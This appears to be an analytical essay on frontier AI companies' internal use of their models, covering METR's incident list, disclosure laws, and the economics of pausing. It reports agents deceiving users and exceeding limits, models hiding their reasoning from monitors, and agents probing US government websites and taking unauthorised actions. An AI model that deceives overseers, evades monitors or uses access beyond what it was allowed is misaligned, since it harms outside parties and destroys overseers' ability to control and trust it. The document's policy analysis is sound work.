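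METR collected examples for the assessment and has kept adding to them. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 cases the agent exceeded its limits and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely.

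No agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that did erase the evidence would probably not be on the list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from documents about Anthropic's models and three come from OpenAI. The difference probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how its models behave. A developer that describes its faults in detail can easily look more dangerous than one that doesn't report them.

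METR also acknowledges the limits of its access. Any company could have left the project without METR telling the public, so outsiders can't know whether a fifth company started and withdrew. The companies could redact information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, partly because its work depends on good relations with them.

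The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. Even so, a reader commented, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." As long as companies can refuse the next assessment, METR has to consider whether it will lose access by criticizing them.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

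*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that by late 2026 many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The companies had struggled to contain these models in internal tests. According to the sources, some of the models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it.

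Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, though outsiders might still get products for business, science and mathematics. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models, and several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. The sources are anonymous, so it's hard to tell how common these views are.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, which doesn't address the worry about models kept internal. Anthropic replied more directly, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said that its responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It cited delays in the early training of a recent model, which gave it time to improve security.

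Anthropic is right about most of the risks described above. Keeping a model inside the company stops criminals from signing up to use it, but it doesn't stop sabotage, escape or theft. It also makes abuse by insiders more worrying, because nobody else would have an equally powerful model to defend themselves with.

The effect on the developer's care is harder to predict. If only the developer used the system, it would bear more of the harm from everyday faults itself. But it would also lose the kind of customer complaints that revealed faults in Claude Code and Codex, and it would no longer fear losing customers. It would probably have more reason to fix faults that disrupt its own work and less reason to fix others.

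### What the laws require and what they leave unseen

California, New York and the European Union all have rules that cover internal use. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the Californian law, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is very similar. The main duties on internal use fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Companies can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. The table's account of the code draws on Kwon and Casper, with the deadlines taken from the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

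| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for managing risks | Public, and must cover internal use | Public, and must cover internal use | Covers the model's whole life, including development |
| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | No fixed schedule, but the developer must reassess a model after material changes |
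| Detailed report on a model | Public, when outsiders get the model | Public, when outsiders get the model | To the regulator, before the model goes on the market |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach |

Both states define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer that keeps its strongest model in-house never has to publish a report on that model's risks, though it still has to publish a general plan and send the state confidential summaries. The EU is similar in practice. Kwon and Casper think its rules probably cover most models that developers use internally, but regulators would mainly see a high-level description of the company's procedures until the model went on the market.

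The state laws also leave a lot to the developer's judgement. Developers must review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Regulators receive summaries without the underlying test results and have no independent way to check them. If staff retrain a model slightly every day and keep giving it new tools between reports, each change may look too small to mention, but three months of changes could add up to a very different system.

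The laws cover some of the risks better than others. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That would cover a scheming model if someone detected the deception. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. A foreign government could therefore steal a developer's most dangerous model, and the developer would not have to file an incident report unless the theft led to such harm.

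Insiders could abuse a model in ways that fall outside the definitions of catastrophe in California's and New York's laws. Both laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. If an executive personally directed a model to gain political power, that would probably fit none of these categories. California protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but New York's act has no such protection, according to Kwon and Casper.

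The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) lists late amendments that made SB 53 less strict. They removed risk assessments of internal models from public disclosure, dropped independent audits planned from 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Business groups still objected to the quarterly summary reports, warning that hackers or foreign governments might steal them from the state agency. This is a reasonable argument for keeping details confidential, but not for doing without independent checks.

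### How disclosure could make outside harm count

Disclosure could raise the share of the harm that a developer expects to pay for. Suppose an accident would do $1,000 million of harm, as in the earlier worked example, and the developer bears 5% of it directly. It pays for the rest only if the victims can trace the accident to it. If they can do this one time in ten, the developer expects to bear 14.5% of the harm and will spend $3.7 million on care. If good records of internal use let them trace half of accidents, it expects to bear 52.5% and will spend $16.6 million.

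This calculation assumes that courts would make the developer pay and that it could afford to. The current laws do little to help victims trace the source of a harm, because both states exempt the reports on internal use from public-records requests. New York's act also gives victims no new right to sue, though they keep their rights under other laws.

The fines are too small to change much by themselves. In the worked example, a developer that bears a fifth of the harm would be about $8 million worse off if it took as much care as society would want. A $1 million fine wouldn't change its decision, even if it were certain to pay, and neither would New York's $3 million maximum for repeat offenders. The fines also apply when developers break their own published plans or fail to report, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal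 Standard* (2025) criticises the Californian law for relying on transparency, which it argues is insufficient.

Disclosure can still influence developers through their reputations. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies like to be seen as the best in their industry, and cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Disclosure can also teach developers things they didn't learn from using their own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found weaknesses, and the companies used those findings to strengthen the safeguards.

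Anthropic supported SB 53, telling California's legislators that without the law, companies could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" as they competed. Anthropic relies heavily on its own models, and its warning amounts to an admission that self-interest may not keep the industry careful. It also said the law would formalise what it already did, so it may have expected the law to burden its rivals more.

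Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what their internal models can do, what the models are used for, what safeguards they have and who is in charge of them. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted outsiders would see the sensitive details. Some disclosures could backfire. If a company revealed that it had moved a lot of computing power to internal research, for example, its rivals might speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues suggest normalised figures or private reports in such cases, which would protect the company's secrets but make it harder for the public to put pressure on it.

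Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single type of report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. A developer would write one whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that this use was safe. METR's list of incidents suggests that a company can look safer than its rivals just by publishing less, and a common standard would also make that harder.

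Someone would still have to check the reports. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where American regulators have on-site inspectors who can see monitoring data as it comes in. New York's act will require developers to register. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher of risk and insurance guidance. The state will learn from the register which companies to watch, but not which models they run internally.

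## How dependence raises the cost of stopping

A developer that finds a serious fault in a model can stop using it until someone fixes the fault, but stopping costs more when the model does more of the company's work. Reliance therefore raises the cost of a pause that might prevent an accident, although it also gives the developer more to lose if an accident happens.

### The price of a month without the model

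A pause costs the company the daily value of using the model, V, times the number of days lost, D. In return, the probability of an accident falls by Δp, and the company saves that fraction of the harm it would have borne itself, s·H. The company gains from pausing only if

Δp·s·H > V·D

A hypothetical company has 1,000 researchers who each use $2,400 of AI a day, the figure for OpenAI's median researcher in October. A 30-day pause would cost it $72 million. An accident would do $5 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $1 billion. The company would gain from pausing only if the pause cut the chance of an accident by more than 7.2 percentage points. If it counted all the harm, the threshold would be 1.44 points. A pause that cut the chance by 5 points would prevent $250 million of expected harm but save the company only $50 million, leaving it $22 million worse off.

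| | Cost of the pause | Risk it must remove for the company to gain | Risk it must remove if all the harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $72 million | 7.2 points | 1.44 points |
| The value of use doubles | $144 million | 14.4 points | 2.88 points |
| The value of use and the company's share of the harm both double | $144 million | 7.2 points | 2.88 points |
| An older model can do three-quarters of the work | $18 million | 1.8 points | 0.36 points |

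Doubling the value of use doubles both thresholds. The last column should rise, because it is reasonable to accept somewhat more risk from a more useful model. But the gap between the columns also doubles, from just under 6 points to more than 11, and the company won't make the pauses that fall in this gap, even though it should.

Wider use also exposes more of the developer's own work to the model's faults. If the harm the developer could suffer doubles along with the value it gets from the model, it is as willing to pause as before. Growing dependence therefore makes it more reluctant to pause only if that value grows faster than its potential losses. The two may well grow together for an agent that can wreck the developer's codebase. But if the danger is that the model might help a stranger attack a hospital, the developer's losses won't grow in step with the value it gets from the model.

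The real cost of a pause could be well below $72 million. Staff can often go back to an older model, unless it has the same fault. The company can also sell the computing power they would have used. OpenAI would have had plenty of buyers in September. It was so short of capacity that month that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. But engineers who have written no code for months may work more slowly without the model than they did before they had it.

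A pause also has to remove the risk, not just postpone it. If staff wait 30 days and switch the same model back on, they have spent $72 million for very little benefit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint about the pauses of summer 2026 in Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). He called them a good first step but thought the companies still lacked "serious preventative controls" and needed to use the extra time to build them.

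### How much faster the models make research

The price of using AI is a poor measure of its value. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but more code does not necessarily make much difference to the next model. METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closer to measuring what a company would lose by stopping.

Between August 12 and October 29, METR's staff studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's (2026) summary of the findings, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute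 as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

The estimate is uncertain. Much of the public evidence comes from a single index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's models improved about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025. That figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team said it would not have been surprised by an overall rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

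METR's central figures allow a rough estimate of how much research progress a pause would lose. If research moves at 2.0 times its old pace, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. Thirty days without the models would therefore lose Anthropic about 12 days of progress at its current speed. If the true pace is only 1.3 times the old one, the loss is between 5 and 6 days, and if it is 3 times, 16 days. A delay of one or two weeks seems short if it removes a serious risk, although a company racing its rivals may see it differently.

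In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives reasons to think the loss would be bigger. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. The argument starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on both computing power and better methods. If computing power supplied half of the old growth and hasn't sped up, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times the labour.

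Cotra also expects each discovery to be harder than the last, so the help from AI must keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. If that is right, staff who lost their models would make discoveries more slowly than they did before they had them, because the easier discoveries have already been made.

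In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had made a related criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, finding that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Staff who overestimate how much a model helps them will also overestimate how much they would lose without it.

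*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is now the main cause of the speed-up, as well as the analysis of what might slow research down. An outsider would need those details to work out how much Anthropic would lose by pausing. Few people could therefore check the company's claim if it told a regulator that stopping would be ruinous or told the public that it would be easy.

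### Anthropic's August report and its reply

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. The company reaches that threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its August public risk report, the company said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR could read. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),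 METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive. In the remarks Brinsa reports, he didn't answer the criticism of the public wording. A few days before METR published its findings on November 5, Anthropic had said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

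The difference between 1.97 and 2 is weak evidence that Anthropic was hiding the acceleration. Anthropic showed METR the less flattering version, and a company that wanted to hide the acceleration would be unlikely to have invited evaluators in for 11 weeks. Still, the case shows a weakness in any rule that requires a developer to become more careful when its models become useful enough, because the developer that measures the usefulness is also the one that has to take the extra precautions.

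### Rivals

Competition makes a pause cost the developer more without adding much to the cost for everyone together. Suppose the invented company would also lose $200 million in future sales because a rival uses the month to get ahead. The pause would then cost the company $272 million, and the company would gain only if the pause removed more than 27.2 points of risk. If all the harm counts, the threshold stays at about 1.44 points, because the rival gains the sales that the company loses. This assumes that the rival's model is equally good and equally safe.

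If all the companies paused at once, none would lose sales to the others, and the company's threshold would fall back to 7.2 points. This is the main reason to coordinate, and the companies know it. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way of slowing development if that became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours. At an OpenAI staff meeting in September, Sam Altman also discussed a voluntary pause that rival companies would join, though Siddiqui notes that the companies may find it hard to agree.

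In mid-August, OpenAI announced its new precautions, while Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the difference could put the companies on different release schedules just as both prepared to sell shares to the public. Within three weeks, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too.

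One proposal would reduce the competitive motive by requiring a company to offer a new model to researchers at rival companies as soon as its own staff could use it. A private model would then no longer give its developer an advantage in building the next one, so companies would have less reason to rush to automate research. Rivals' safety teams could also examine the model and might find faults that its developer had missed. No other company could test the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

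This would probably weaken the incentive to race, but it does much less to reduce what a developer loses by stopping. Suppose a developer finds a fault and withdraws the model from its own staff. If rivals keep their access, they go on working with its best tool while its own researchers don't, which leaves it worse off than a private pause would. The proposal reduces the developer's loss only if everyone loses access together. Even then, the developer loses the $72 million of work, and a dangerous fault would have spread to several companies instead of one.

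Sharing would also help companies that are behind catch up, which could speed up the field in the short run and increase the number of companies that would have to agree to any slowdown. A developer might offer rivals a weakened version or charge an absurdly high price. Coding models earn a lot from customers, so companies would still want to build better ones. I expect sharing would matter less than a rule that ends everyone's access when a serious fault appears.

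### Checking the work less

A developer can weigh the risk only if its staff notice the faults, and people tend to check a machine less closely once they trust it. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a problem. Participants caught fewer of the system's misses when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. When they had nothing to do but watch the gauges, they had little trouble catching the misses.

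Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick similarly found in 1999 that people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring a simulated flight than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it didn't point out, and sometimes followed its advice when their other instruments showed it was wrong.

Both experiments used short sessions in a simulator, so they can't show what happens to a software engineer over a year. But an engineer who supervises several agents while doing other work is in much the same position as the participants who had to fly the aircraft and watch the gauges. An agent that nearly always succeeds is also the kind of consistently reliable system that people stop monitoring.

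Engineers can also check code less closely without becoming complacent. If they ship eight times as much code and spend the same hours reviewing it, each change gets an eighth of the review time. Anthropic's automated reviewer makes up for some of this, but it is also a Claude model.

In the invented example, suppose a pause would remove 10 points of risk. That exceeds the threshold of 7.2, so the company should pause even for purely selfish reasons. But if its staff notice only half of the warning signs and estimate the reduction at 5 points, the company will carry on. The decision-makers may know even less than the staff. Several employees of leading AI companies told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how severe the safety risks were.

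### Pauses that happened anyway

Despite these costs, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their most valuable work in 2026. The usefulness of AI systems can also give developers a reason to be careful. OpenAI cited the speed of its own research as one reason for its precautions in August, writing that "rapid progress in our internal research" had added urgency to its work on safeguards.

OpenAI paused the training of its latest models on September 25, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes two of them. In one, agents found developer keys for the Department of Education's data but gathered only public information. In the other, they took freely available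 information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this attempt.

OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. Three days later it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

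OpenAI had set a condition for restarting training but no date. By early December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called the latest frontier model, so it had probably resumed at least some training by then. The release doesn't show which safeguards OpenAI added or how much training it gave up.

Outside harm and publicity explain the September pause better than OpenAI's own exposure does. The reported incidents involved other people's websites, did little direct harm, and didn't disrupt OpenAI's work. They had happened months earlier, but the pause came within hours of the disclosure. Lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, although President Trump said that the US would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI wasn't simply trying to avert a federal crackdown. Publicity probably mattered because it raised the share of the harm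 from any future accident that OpenAI could expect to bear.

What staff saw may have played a larger part in the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns. But a company that holds back a release loses sales and can still use the model itself, and neither the delay nor the training pause required staff to give up models they already had. The clearest case of OpenAI giving up a model its staff were using is still its withdrawal of the long-running model from a limited group of staff.

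Anthropic's training pause lasted several weeks. Nolan reports that it followed two incidents disclosed in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Here too, the trigger was behaviour that affected people outside the company. Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but hoped that next time the companies would act "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

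Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. This inconveniences researchers, and it protects outsiders from Anthropic's agents at least as much as it protects Anthropic. But it also makes the company's models harder to steal, so Anthropic could have done it purely out of self-interest.

The security delay that Anthropic described to Mills in November is the best candidate for a pause prompted by the company's own exposure. It held up pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. Mills doesn't link the delay to any particular incident, and a developer has an obvious interest in being able to guard a valuable model before creating it. But stolen weights could do far more harm to the public than to Anthropic, and the company mentioned the delay while answering questions about whether its unreleased models were safe. Stopping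 was also easier at that stage, because the delay held back future work without taking away a tool that staff already used.
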